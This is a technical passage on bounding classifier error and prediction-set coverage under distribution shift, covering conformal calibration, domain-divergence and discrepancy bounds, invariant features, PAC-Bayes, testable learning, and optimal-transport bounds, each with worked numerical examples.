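Overall coverage of 95% can hide very poor coverage for a rare class. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on clip art of 65 kinds of household and office objects and applied it to photographs. Overall coverage was 98.1%, above the 90% target, but coverage for the worst class was 19.2%. Using a separate source threshold for each class raised the worst-class figure to 86.4% and roughly doubled the size of the sets. In a harder shift between two datasets of recorded human actions, the worst class had zero coverage and the separate thresholds hardly helped.

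Their two-worlds result implies that no label-free method can fix this in general, and the proof also shows how much larger the prediction sets must be. Suppose that 20% of target inputs fall in a region A where a class c gets poor scores, and that inputs of class c outside A make up another 5% of the target. In one world every input in A belongs to c, and in the other none does. To cover 90% of class c in the first world, a method must include c in the sets for at least 87.5% of the inputs in A. Without labels it can't tell the two worlds apart, so in the second world it adds the same labels, an average of at least 0.175 unnecessary labels per target input.

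Labelled target cases remove the ambiguity. Han and colleagues use a labelled sample of each class to set its threshold high enough that, with probability 1 − δ, every class reaches its coverage. With m labelled cases of a class, the highest finite threshold the method can set is their highest score, which is too low if all m scores fall below the required level. This happens with probability (1 − α)^m, which the method requires to be at most δ/2K for K classes. Until m is large enough, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains that class.

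For 60 classes, 90% coverage and δ = 0.05, each class needs at least 74 labelled cases, or 4,440 in all. For two classes, 95% coverage and δ = 0.01, each class needs at least 117. These minimums only make the thresholds finite, and the prediction sets can still be large. With 79 labels per class in the 60-class problem, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class calibration on the same labels. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

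Placing all K thresholds within a tolerance t of their ideal values requires a total number of labels proportional to K · log K / t², so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no procedure with fixed class counts can do better in the worst case. Rare classes increase the number of labels needed when the labels come from a random stream. In a simulation with 345 classes, the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest. The operator labelled enough cases to fill every class's quota if all classes had been equally common, but on average 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

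### Calibrating with an audit model

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) also use a small labelled sample from the target, but they devote part of it to learning where the old classifier fails. They train an audit model on one half of the sample to predict whether the classifier is right about an input, using the input and signals such as the classifier's confidence. In a two-class problem, they then assign the classifier's label the audit model's probability that it is right, and give the other label the remaining probability. They apply ordinary split conformal prediction to the other half of the sample to turn these probabilities into prediction sets.

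Since the calibration labels come from the target, average coverage holds under any kind of shift, however poor the audit model is. The audit model affects where the misses fall. If 90% of the target is familiar and 10% is new, sets with 90% coverage could miss every new case. In the main test, a classifier trained to detect tumours in tissue images from one hospital received 10% of its test images from another. Ordinary conformal sets, calibrated on 200 to 2,000 target labels, covered 90% overall but fell short on the images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited sets covered more of those images and were about the same size on average.

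A second version of the method calibrates the sets so that coverage also holds separately for inputs that the audit model classifies as reliable or unreliable. Coverage for the truly unreliable inputs therefore depends on how accurately the audit model identifies them. In Zhou and colleagues' theorem, a group's coverage can drop by up to (1 + α) times the share of all inputs that the model puts in the wrong group, divided by the group's own share. If the unreliable inputs make up 20% of the target and the model misplaces 5% of all inputs, a 90% guarantee could drop by up to 27.5 points for that group. Zhou and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it depends on the audit model, because a good audit model is hard to train on a few labels and half the sample must be kept out of its training.

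## Computing a domain-divergence bound

A domain-divergence bound requires less specific knowledge of the shift than the earlier bounds, which depend on details such as which groups grew or which classes became more common. It is the sum of the source error, a measure of the distance between the old and new inputs, and an allowance for possible changes in how inputs are labeled. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves the best-known version for two-class classifiers, and much of the later theory about adapting classifiers to new data starts from it. The bound rarely gives an operator a usable number, and several later results were meant to fix this.

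### Deriving the bound

Let H be a class of models that includes the deployed classifier f, such as all networks with a given architecture. Let ε_S(h, h′) and ε_T(h, h′) be the shares of source and target inputs on which models h and h′ disagree. If two labels for an input differ, any third label must differ from at least one of them. The disagreement between two models is therefore at most the sum of their disagreements with any third model. This triangle inequality also holds when one of the three is the true labelling.

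Let b be the model in H with the lowest sum of source and target error. That sum is the joint error λ. The bound takes four steps:

1. By the triangle inequality, ε_T(f) ≤ ε_T(b) + ε_T(f, b).
2. The disagreement on the target is at most the disagreement on the source plus the change between them, so ε_T(f, b) ≤ ε_S(f, b) + |ε_T(f, b) − ε_S(f, b)|.
3. By the triangle inequality again, ε_S(f, b) ≤ ε_S(f) + ε_S(b).
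4. Nobody knows which model b is, so replace the change in step 2 with the largest change for any pair of models in H.

Adding these up gives

ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(f) + ½ d_HΔH + λ, where ½ d_HΔH = max over h, h′ in H of |ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)|.

The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, is named after the symmetric-difference class HΔH, which contains, for each pair of models, the set of inputs on which they disagree. Suppose one spam filter flags emails with the word "free" and another flags emails with the word "winner". They disagree on emails that contain exactly one of the two words. If such emails rise from 5% to 12% of the mail, the change for this pair is 7 percentage points. The divergence is twice the largest such change over all pairs.

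The derivation doesn't assume covariate shift. The relation between inputs and labels may change, and λ accounts for the effect. If no model in H has low error on both distributions, λ is large and so is the bound.

### The running example

Suppose the models in H can treat the three groups in any way, and the cases inside each group haven't changed. Group C's share rose from 10% to 50%, and group A's fell by the same amount. No region's share changed by more, so half the divergence is 0.4. This is also the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is the largest change in the share of any set of inputs.

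A domain classifier also gives 0.4. The best one predicts "old" for A and "new" for C, and its prediction for B doesn't matter because B is equally common in both samples. If it predicts "old" for B, it is right on 90% of old cases and 50% of new ones, or 70% of data split evenly between old and new. Ben-David and colleagues show how to convert the best classifier's error e into a divergence. Here half the divergence is 1 − 2e, which is 0.4 when e = 30%.

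The bound is 6% + 40% + λ = 46% + λ, before any margin for sampling. Reweighting and the group error rates both give a target error of 11.6%. The divergence bound is much higher because it allows for the classifier being wrong on all of the 40% of probability that moved into C, even though it was right on 82% of C in the old labeled data.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, consider this a general weakness of distances between distributions. They compare a problem where overlap holds, so reweighting would work, with one where overlap fails, yet a standard distance between the samples is smaller in the second problem. They propose a measure that counts only regions where the source is rare and the target is at least as common as the source. This measure is 0 in the problem with overlap and 0.33 in the other.

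The bound depends on the choice of H as well as on the data. If H contains only the deployed classifier, the divergence is zero because there is no pair of models whose predictions could differ. But λ is then the classifier's source error plus its target error, 6% + 11.6% = 17.6%, and adding the source error again gives a bound of 23.6%. That is lower than 46%, but the operator can't compute it without already knowing the target error. A smaller class reduces the divergence, which the operator can measure, but increases λ, which requires target labels.

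### Why the bound is hard to compute

For neural networks, nobody can search every pair of models for the largest change in disagreement. The usual substitute is to train a domain classifier with error e and compute 1 − 2e. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this value is too low for a valid bound. Training may miss the best separating model, since finding it is intractable even for linear classifiers. The search also covers only single models, while HΔH contains the disagreement regions of all pairs.

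Underestimating the divergence makes the computed bound too low. If a weak domain classifier in the running example were right on only 52% of balanced data, half the divergence would be estimated at 4 points. An operator who also assumed that λ was zero would compute a bound of 10%, which is within the 12% limit but below the 11.6% that the group rates imply.

The sampling margin is also very large. If v is the VC dimension of H (a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is) and m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the theorem adds

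4 · √((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

For linear classifiers on 1,600 features, v is 1,601. With 5,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 970 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 98 million inputs from each distribution. Even for models whose only input is membership in the three groups, where v is 3, the formula gives a margin of 44 points. Bounding the three group shares directly would give a much smaller margin.

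Ben-David and colleagues didn't try to compute a valid bound in their own experiment, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They considered 1,600 labelled reviews per product type far too few for the bound to be meaningful. For two of the source types, books and DVDs, the estimated distance to clothing reviews was by itself above one half. But the distance correlated well with the loss from training on one product type and testing on another. So the domain-classifier distance can help rank shifts by how worrying they are, even if it is useless as a limit on the error.

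They also left λ out, which was reasonable for reviews because one list of positive and negative words probably works for every product. In general, an operator with enough target labels to estimate λ could use them to measure the deployed classifier's error instead.

Finally, the bound holds for every model in H at once, but the operator has deployed only one. Disagreement-discrepancy bounds are based on fixing the deployed model and searching only for models that disagree with it.

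### The discrepancy distance

*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the divergence to other loss functions. Its discrepancy distance is the largest change from source to target data, over all pairs of models, in the average loss between the two models' outputs. The loss can be squared error, so the distance also applies to regression. With 0-1 loss, the distance equals half the HΔH-divergence.

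Their bound on the target error has four terms:

- the lowest target error of any model in H;
- the rate at which f disagrees, on the source, with the best source model;
- the discrepancy distance;
- the rate at which the best source model and the best target model disagree on the source.

Neither this bound nor the earlier one is always lower, but the earlier one can be up to three times as high. For example, if H contains only the deployed classifier and the two distributions are the same, the earlier bound is three times the classifier's error, while this bound equals the error. With the same one-model class in the running example, this bound would be exactly 11.6%. That result is correct but circular, because the bound's first term is the unknown target error.

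Mansour and colleagues also reweight the labelled cases to minimize the discrepancy. They show that the discrepancy can't fall below the share of new inputs in any HΔH region that contains no old ones. If 40% of the new images come from a new scanner and some pair of models disagrees on exactly those images, the discrepancy is at least 0.4 whatever the weights. The running example has no such gap, so weights of 1/3, 1 and 5 bring the divergence to zero, though they raise the weighted source error to 11.6%. The bound becomes 11.6% plus the joint error of the reweighted source and the target. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* warns that reweighting can raise the joint error by an arbitrary amount without the operator noticing.

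### Replacing the joint error with a change in the labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replaced λ with a term that is easier to interpret. Let r_S(x) and r_T(x) be the source and target labelling rules. For two classes, their bound is

ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(f) + d + min{E_S|r_S − r_T|, E_T|r_S − r_T|},

where d is the same as half the HΔH-divergence if the models output plain labels. The last term is the share of inputs that the two rules label differently, measured on the source or on the target, whichever is smaller. If the mailbox owner from the first section starts to count newsletters as spam, and newsletters are 10% of the mail, the term is 10 points. Under covariate shift it is zero, so the running example gets a bound of 46% with no unknown term left over.

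The bound needs a class H rich enough to contain the labelling rules, although the theorem, as Chen and Xia quote it, allows any class. If H contained only the deployed classifier, d would be zero and the formula would give 6% in the running example, below the 11.6% that the group rates imply.

The new term can also be arbitrary when overlap fails. In the two-worlds example, 40% of the target came from a new scanner. If the source contains every other kind of image in the same relative proportions, d is 0.4, and the source average of |r_S − r_T| is zero in both worlds because the source has no images from the new scanner. With a source error of 5%, the bound is 45%, which is valid even in the reversed world, where the error is 41%. But if the source also has images from a retired scanner, each average includes images for which one of the two rules is undefined, so the term is as arbitrary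 as the concept shift in the example based on Chen and Xia's work.

### Features that hide the shift

Many training methods try to reduce the divergence by training a network so that its internal features look alike on source and target data while its source error stays low. These methods aim to lower the target error, but low source error and low divergence don't guarantee this, because the bound also includes λ, which can rise during training.

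Johansson and colleagues prove that switching from the raw input to learned features can only lower the divergence and can only raise λ. The models that use the features are a subset of the models that use the input, so there are fewer pairs of models that could disagree and fewer candidates for a model that does well on both distributions.

Their example has two measurements, each between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 if the second measurement is positive. The two measurements always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. If the network keeps only one measurement, the divergence is zero, because each measurement has the same distribution in source and target. A threshold on either one also predicts every source label. But the target error is 0% if the network keeps the second measurement and 100% if it keeps the first. The source labels and target inputs aren't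 enough to tell which error it has.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the features make the source and target distributions match but leave no classifier accurate on both. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A model that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect on both, so λ is zero. The feature map adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. The two input distributions are then identical, but the labels are opposite at every point, so the source and target errors of any classifier on these features add up to 100%. A classifier with a source error of 6% has a target error of 94%, and lowering the source error raises the target error.

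They also prove that invariant features force a trade-off between source and target error whenever the two domains have different class shares. At the fever clinic, label shift raised the share of patients who are sick from 10% to 50%. If the features have the same distribution before and after the shift, the classifier flags the same share of patients both times. Its error is at least the gap between the share it flags and the share who are sick, so its source and target errors must add up to at least 40%. With a source error of 11%, the target error is at least 29%.

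Operators can make the same mistake without retraining anything. A divergence computed on a network's last layer is usually lower than one computed on its inputs, but the corresponding λ applies only to models built on that layer.

### Averaging over many classifiers

PAC-Bayesian bounds, like the one that Enabe and Provasi tested, limit the average error of a random family of classifiers, such as the members of an ensemble. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, use this averaging to avoid searching for the worst pair. They measure how often two randomly drawn classifiers disagree, on average, on the source and on the target. The change in this average between the two domains never exceeds the change for the worst pair, and the operator can estimate the average change from unlabelled data.

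When two members disagree on a two-class problem, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error is therefore half the disagreement rate plus the share of inputs that both get wrong. Unlabelled target data is enough to measure the disagreement rate, but measuring the share that both get wrong requires labels. One of the two bounds in the paper leaves the change in that share as an unknown term, much like λ.

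The other bound takes the share of source inputs that two members both get wrong and multiplies it by a factor that reflects how much more common some inputs have become. In the simplest case, the factor is the largest importance weight, which is 5 in the running example. The bound also adds half the members' disagreement rate on the target and a term for any part of the target that lies outside the source, which is zero here. Suppose two random members of an ensemble disagree on 8% of the target and are both wrong on 3% of the source. The average member's error on the target is then at most 4% + 5 × 3% = 19%. The error of their majority vote can be up to twice the average member's error.

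### Certifying a classifier or rejecting the data

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid computing the divergence by letting the algorithm refuse. It receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and it either rejects or outputs a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε when some model in the class fits both distributions perfectly. Otherwise the error is at most a constant times λ, plus ε.
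- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Completeness rules out an algorithm that always rejects. It doesn't require the algorithm to accept any real shift, however harmless.

The basic algorithm rejects if any moment, meaning the average of a product of up to k features, differs too much between source and target. Otherwise it fits the best polynomial of degree k to the source labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. Each model in the class must also lie between two polynomials at every input, and the average squared gap between those polynomials must be small on the source. With 100 yes/no features and k =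 4, there are about 4.1 million moments to compare.

In the running example, this test would reject immediately because group membership is a yes/no feature whose average for group C has moved from 10% to 50%. The operator would learn nothing beyond the original alarm.

Another test, by Klivans and colleagues, can accept a large shift. For linear classifiers through the origin, the algorithm estimates the boundary very accurately from source data, then counts the target inputs so close to the boundary that the remaining uncertainty could change their label. The test therefore accepts a shift that only rearranges inputs far from the boundary.

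The table shows how the running time grows with the number of features d, leaving out constants and slower-growing factors. Here ε is the allowed extra error.

| Model class | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers through the origin | Any standardised log-concave distribution, such as the normal | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All linear classifiers, if one fits perfectly | Normal | d^(log 1/ε) |
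| All linear classifiers, any labels | Normal, or uniform yes/no features | d^(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ linear classifiers | Normal, or uniform yes/no features | d^(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform yes/no features | d^(log(s/ε)) |

The method needs no assumption about the target inputs, but the source inputs must follow one of these simple distributions, which hospital images don't. Even under these distributions, some classes take too long to handle. For convex regions under a normal distribution, every such algorithm needs time exponential in d, much longer than ordinary learning takes.

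*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the source inputs are bounded and satisfy a condition on their moments. It again assumes nothing about the target inputs, but the labels must not be too extreme. For deeper networks with general smooth units, the running time grows like 2^(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε), where t is the depth and k is the number of units in the first layer. With k = 10, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is over 1,200 before constants, so the algorithm isn't yet practical for modern image classifiers.

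The two-worlds argument shows that no algorithm of this kind can remove λ from the guarantee. Suppose some model fits the source labels perfectly and the inputs haven't shifted, so the algorithm must accept. If the labels are reversed on 5% of target inputs, λ is at most 5%, and a classifier that would be nearly perfect without the reversal gets nearly all of that 5% wrong.

### The multiaccuracy benchmark

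For arbitrary labels, the standard guarantee in this framework is λ plus the lowest source error in the class plus ε. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (November 2026) starts from the odd consequence that, even with no shift, this guarantee is three times the lowest error in the class, plus ε. If the best model errs on 6% of cases, for example, λ is 12% and the guarantee is 18% plus ε.

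The paper replaces the target with a quantity called the shift multiaccuracy error:

SMAE(f) = max over h in H of (share of target inputs where f and h disagree − source error of h).

It involves only source labels and target inputs. To get a bound, take the model b that attains λ. The target error of f is at most the target error of b plus the disagreement between f and b on the target. By definition, that disagreement is at most the source error of b plus SMAE(f). Therefore

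ε_T(f) ≤ SMAE(f) + λ.

The older derivation compares f with b on the source, which adds the source error of f to the bound, while the new one compares them directly on the target. A learner can make the SMAE nearly as small as the divergence for its own classifier by first training for multiaccuracy on the source, a weaker relative of the multicalibration condition used with group error rates. This removes the extra source-error term from the guarantee. In the example above with no shift, the guarantee falls from 18% to 12% plus ε, and a further training step can bring the error down to 6% plus a term of order √ε.

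The known algorithms for the standard version carry over to the new one. The paper also proves that, for linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs, every algorithm in a broad family takes at least about d^(1/ε) time.

An operator whose classifier is already in use gains much less. In the running example, let H contain every possible model. The maximum comes from a model h that is right on all of A and B but always contradicts f on C. It disagrees with f on 0.8% + 1.8% + 50% = 52.6% of the target. On the source, h is wrong only on the cases in C that f gets right, which are 8.2% of the source. The SMAE is 52.6% − 8.2% = 44.4%, compared with 46% from the older bound.

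The paper also proves that the SMAE equals the largest possible value of ε_T(f) − λ over all ways of labelling the target inputs. In the running example, the worst case occurs when h gives the true target labels. The classifier's error is then 52.6% and λ is 8.2%. So for this class of models, 44.4% is the lowest number an operator can safely add to λ without assuming more about the target labels.

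## Computing an optimal-transport bound

The domain-divergence bound counts every case that moves to another region as a possible mistake, however short the move. If a new scanner makes every image slightly darker, a domain classifier may separate old images from new ones perfectly, and half the divergence can then reach 100%. An optimal-transport bound instead grows with the distance that cases move. It doesn't require the source and shifted data to overlap, so it can cover inputs that never occurred in the source, but it assumes that the classifier's error rate changes gradually from one input to the next.

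### The distance and the bound

Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, introduce the subject with mines and factories. Ore has to travel from the mines to the factories, and the best plan is the one with the lowest total cost. Here the source distribution is the ore, and the target distribution is what the factories need. A transport plan γ states how much probability goes from each source input to each target input, and the Wasserstein distance W is the average distance under the cheapest plan:

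W(S, T) = min over γ of E_γ[d(x_S, x_T)].

Let η(x) again be the probability that the classifier gets input x wrong. Assume covariate shift, so that η is the same function before and after the shift, and assume that |η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for some constant L. The bound then takes three steps:

1. Every plan starts from the source and ends at the target, so ε_T(f) − ε_S(f) = E_γ[η(x_T) − η(x_S)].
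2. By the smoothness assumption, each of these differences is at most L · d(x_S, x_T).
3. This is true for every plan, including the cheapest one, so ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(f) + L · W(S, T).

In the two-worlds example, 40% of target images came from a new scanner, and reversed labels on those images raised the error from 5% to 41%. Suppose each new image is 0.1 away from an old one and L is 2. The error rate on the new images is then at most 5% + 2 × 0.1 = 25%, and the target error is at most 13%. The smoothness assumption rules out the reversed world even though the source has no images from the new scanner.

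### The running example

Suppose each of the three groups is a single point and any two of them are 0.5 apart. Group A lost 0.4 of the total probability and group C gained it, so the optimal plan moves 0.4 over a distance of 0.5, and the Wasserstein distance W is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The error rate changes most between A and C, from 4% to 18%, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.28.

| Constant L | Added to the source error | Bound |
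|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 5.6 points | 11.6% |
| 2 | 40 points | 46% |
| 5 | 100 points | 106% (vacuous) |

With the true constant, the bound equals the 11.6% error calculated from the group error rates, because all the probability moves along the steepest slope. If the same 40% had moved from A to B, the error would be 6.8%, but the bound would still be 11.6%.

A Lipschitz constant of 2 requires no assumption here, because the error rates of two groups can't differ by more than 100 points. More generally, Wang and Mao (2022) note in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that if any two different cases count as equally far apart, every bounded loss is Lipschitz and the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation distance. This is why the 46% bound matches the one from the domain divergence.

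The operator doesn't know that the constant is 0.28 and has to estimate it from labelled cases. With δ = 0.01 split three ways, the exact limits put A's error at 3.1% or more, C's at 23.1% or less and the source error at 7.0% or less. The constant is then at most 0.40 and the bound is about 15%, close to the 14.9% from the group limits. The transport bound is more useful for target inputs that lie between or beyond the labelled ones, but the labels give no direct evidence about the slope there.

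Estimating the slope from labelled source data can make the bound too low, as in this example adapted from Lee and Raginsky's *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (2017). The source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the classifier makes no mistakes, but it is wrong about every input above 1. Since the labelled cases contain no errors, the estimated slope is zero. If all inputs move up by 0.05, the distance is 0.05 and the estimated bound is 0%, but the true error is 5%.

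### Why 0-1 error breaks the condition

Placing the groups at separate points hides a problem with the smoothness assumption. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, 30% of patients at some point on the classifier's decision boundary are sick. The classifier is wrong about 30% of patients just on the "healthy" side of that point and about 70% just on the "sick" side. The error rate jumps by 40 points over an arbitrarily small distance, so no constant L is large enough. The jump disappears only if the boundary runs where both classes are equally likely.

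The usual remedy is to bound a smoother loss that is never lower than the 0-1 error. Let the margin be the score of the true label minus the highest score of any other label. The ramp loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least θ, and falls linearly in between. If the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance, the ramp loss changes by at most K/θ per unit.

A smaller θ lowers the source ramp loss but increases the amount the shift adds to the bound. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of source cases wrong and another 4% right with margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. With θ = 0.5, the source ramp loss is 8%. If K is 1 and the distance is 0.02, the shift adds 4 points, for a bound of 12%. With θ = 0.25, the source ramp loss falls to 7%, but the slope doubles, so the shift adds 8 points and the bound rises to 15%.

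Lee and Raginsky work out the constant for the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − y·s) for a label y of −1 or +1 and a score s. In their measure of distance between labelled cases, a changed label adds 1. The constant is then at least twice the largest possible score, so it is at least 10 for scores between −5 and 5.

### The network's constant is not enough

When the input moves and the label stays the same, the ramp loss changes by at most K/θ per unit of distance. But the label probabilities also change from input to input. If they change by at most J per unit of distance, measured by total variation, then the expected ramp loss changes by at most K/θ + J per unit of distance. Software can compute an upper limit on K from the network's weights, but J depends on the patients or customers being classified, and estimating it requires labels.

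In the fever clinic, for example, a model that labels everyone healthy has K = 0, but its error would rise from 10% to about 22% when more feverish patients arrive, even under covariate shift. An operator who used only the model's K would compute a bound of 10%.

*Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) gives a bound with separate constants for the predictive model and the true function. The paper uses the bound to justify evaluating the model only on inputs close to its training data, a sensible use of such a bound when the true function's constant is unknown.

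### Three versions of the smoothness assumption

The best-known published bounds assume smooth models rather than a smooth error rate. They follow the derivation of the domain-divergence bound but use W to limit how much the disagreement between models can change, so they still include the unknown joint error λ.

In the 2016 paper, Redko and colleagues assume that the models and the labelling rule belong to a space of functions defined by a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs) and have a norm of at most 1. They also measure distance with the kernel. The limit on the norm replaces the constant, so the bound is ε_S(f) + W + λ, and a limit above 1 would multiply W. This assumption covers the labelling rule, which the network's constant does not. But a classifier that outputs plain labels jumps at its boundary, so it isn't in the space for the usual smooth kernels.

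Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, assume that every model in the class is K-Lipschitz and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The disagreement between two such models changes by at most 2K per unit of distance, so the bound is ε_S(f) + 2K·W + λ. They don't require the labelling rule to be smooth, but if it has sharp steps, no model in the class fits it well and λ is large. They define error as the average gap between the output and the label. A mistake means a gap of at least 0.5, so the share of mistakes can be up to twice that average, and the operator would have to double the whole bound to cover it.

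Shen and colleagues argue that K won't be too large because training usually penalises large weights. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, noting that K becomes extremely large for deep networks. A large K loosens the bound. In the running example, even K = 1 adds 40 points before the doubling.

Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, let the labelling rule break the smoothness condition on a small share of pairs. They call this probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness. For a transport plan that pairs source and target inputs and a labelling function f*, it requires that

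Pr[|f*(x_S) − f*(x_T)| > s · d(x_S, x_T)] ≤ φ(s)

for every slope s. Here f* is the function with the lowest joint error among those that satisfy the condition. A rule that outputs only 0 and 1 can meet this condition if few pairs straddle a class boundary.

The bound of Courty and colleagues starts with the cost of pairing the labelled source cases with target cases that carry the classifier's predicted labels. The cost of each pair is k·s times the distance between the inputs plus the loss between the old label and the new prediction, where k is the loss's Lipschitz constant. The operator can compute this cost without target labels. The bound then adds a sampling margin, the joint error of f*, and k·M·φ(s), where M is the largest difference between two values of f*. It doesn't contain the classifier's source error. Confidence Optimal Transport, an estimator without a guarantee, also compares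 predictions with labels through a transport cost.

The best slope s minimizes the sum of the two terms that depend on it. Suppose k and M are both 1, the paired inputs are 0.02 apart on average, and 6% of the pairs have a prediction that differs from the old label. With s = 1, the pairing term is 8%, and if φ(1) is 20%, the sum is 28%. With s = 5, the pairing term is 16%, and if φ(5) is 3%, the sum is 19%. But φ and the joint error both depend on f*, which the operator can't find without target labels.

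### Moving only the excess

Ordinary transport has to match the two distributions exactly, so it moves probability unnecessarily when one kind of input has become more common. *Connecting Sufficient Conditions for Domain Adaptation* (Dhouib and Maghsudi, 2022) studies a relaxed version in which the plan may use each unit of source probability up to 1 + β times, so it only has to move the part of the target that exceeds 1 + β times the source. In return, the bound adds β times the source error.

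In the running example with L = 2, assuming that some model in the class makes no mistakes on the source, ordinary transport (β = 0) gives a bound of 46% + λ. With β = 1, 30% of the probability has to move instead of 40%, and the bound is 6% + 30% + 6% = 42% + λ. With β = 4, nothing has to move, because C is five times as common as before and β = 4 allows that increase. The bound is then 6% + 24% = 30% + λ, which, apart from λ, matches the 30% from Ben-David's simple overlap argument. The relaxation helps here only if L is above 1.2, since otherwise moving the probability adds no more to the bound than the penalty does.

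### Estimating the distance in many dimensions

The operator has only samples from the two distributions. The simplest estimate of W, the plug-in estimate, is the value of W between those samples. It is accurate with three groups but much too high with many features, because even two samples from the same distribution have no points in common, so nearly every case has to move to reach a partner.

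Suppose inputs have 20 features, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and nothing has shifted. Together, balls of radius 0.68 around the 5,000 old cases cover at most 6% of the space. At least 94% of new cases are then more than 0.68 from every old case, so the plug-in distance averages at least 0.64 even though the true distance is zero. With L = 0.28, that adds 18 points to the error bound. With 500 million old cases, the average plug-in distance is still at least 0.36.

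Chen and Xia note that the bias shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size and d the number of dimensions. Halving the bias takes 2^d times as much data, or about a million times as much for 20 features, and image classifiers often have hundreds or thousands of internal features. The bias is at least safe, since it makes the bound too high.

The sampling margin in the 2016 bound of Redko and colleagues does not grow with the number of dimensions, but it applies only above a minimum sample size that does. With 5,000 cases on each side and δ = 0.01, the margin is a little over 7 points. The minimum comes from a result that limits how far a sample lies from its distribution, and it grows at least as fast as (1/t)^(d+2) for a tolerance t and d features. For 20 features and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 10^22 cases times an unspecified constant.

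### The entropic-transport bound

Chen and Xia's *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* gives a bound whose terms can all be estimated from labelled samples of both distributions. The bound relies on a transport plan that pairs old and new inputs, as does their definition of concept shift, described earlier.

The plan comes from entropic optimal transport, which minimises the average distance plus a weighted relative-entropy term, where β now denotes the weight. This term penalises plans that differ from random pairing, so it spreads each input over more partners. It also makes the best plan unique and fast to compute. On 10,000 cases from each side, raising β from 0.001 to 0.2 cut the running time from 15 to 7 seconds and changed the estimates by only a few per cent.

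The bound has two shift terms. The covariate term S_Cov is the minimised transport cost, including the entropy part. The concept term S_Cpt is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs. If the model h has Lipschitz constant L_h, and the loss has constants L_ℓ for changes in the label and L′_ℓ for changes in the output, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h · L′_ℓ · S_Cov + L_ℓ · S_Cpt.

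The bound has no λ and applies to regression and to classification with any number of classes. It doesn't apply to 0-1 error, which isn't Lipschitz in the model's output. The constants can also be large. For two-class cross-entropy with outputs kept between 1% and 99%, L′_ℓ is 100.

The concept term can be positive even when the labelling rule stays the same. In the fever clinic under covariate shift, the share of patients with a fever rises from 17% to 45%. The optimal plan therefore pairs 28% of the patients across groups, matching old patients without a fever to new patients with one. The chance of being sick is 2.4% without a fever and 47.1% with one, so the concept term is 0.28 × 44.7% = 12.5 points. If the two groups are a distance of 1 apart and all three constants are 1, the bound without the entropy term is 11% + 28% + 12.5% = 51.5%, about twice the true error of 25%.

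Chen and Xia estimate S_Cpt by averaging the distance between the labels of paired old and new cases, which requires target labels. Without them, the operator has to assume a limit on S_Cpt. Setting that limit to zero means assuming that paired inputs have the same label probabilities, which is false in the clinic.

The estimator of S_Cov needs no labels and deals with the dimension problem. It works as follows:

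1. Split the old inputs into two halves and the new inputs into two halves.
2. Compute the plug-in distance between the first halves of old and new, and between the second halves. Both contain the shift and the sampling bias.
3. Compute the distance between the two old halves, and between the two new halves. These contain only sampling bias.
4. Subtract the average of the squares in step 3 from the average of the squares in step 2, and take the square root of the result's absolute value.

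For example, if both distances in step 2 are 0.50 and those in step 3 are 0.45 and 0.47, the estimate is √(0.25 − 0.212), or about 0.20. In simulations with normal distributions in 70 dimensions, this estimator stayed close to the true distance, while the plug-in estimate was far too high.

The correction removes the one-sided error that made the plug-in estimate safe, so the corrected distance can be too low. Chen and Xia prove that large errors become exponentially unlikely as the samples grow, but only above an unspecified sample size and only for β = 0. Their guarantee for the concept term requires β above zero, so no value of β gives both guarantees.

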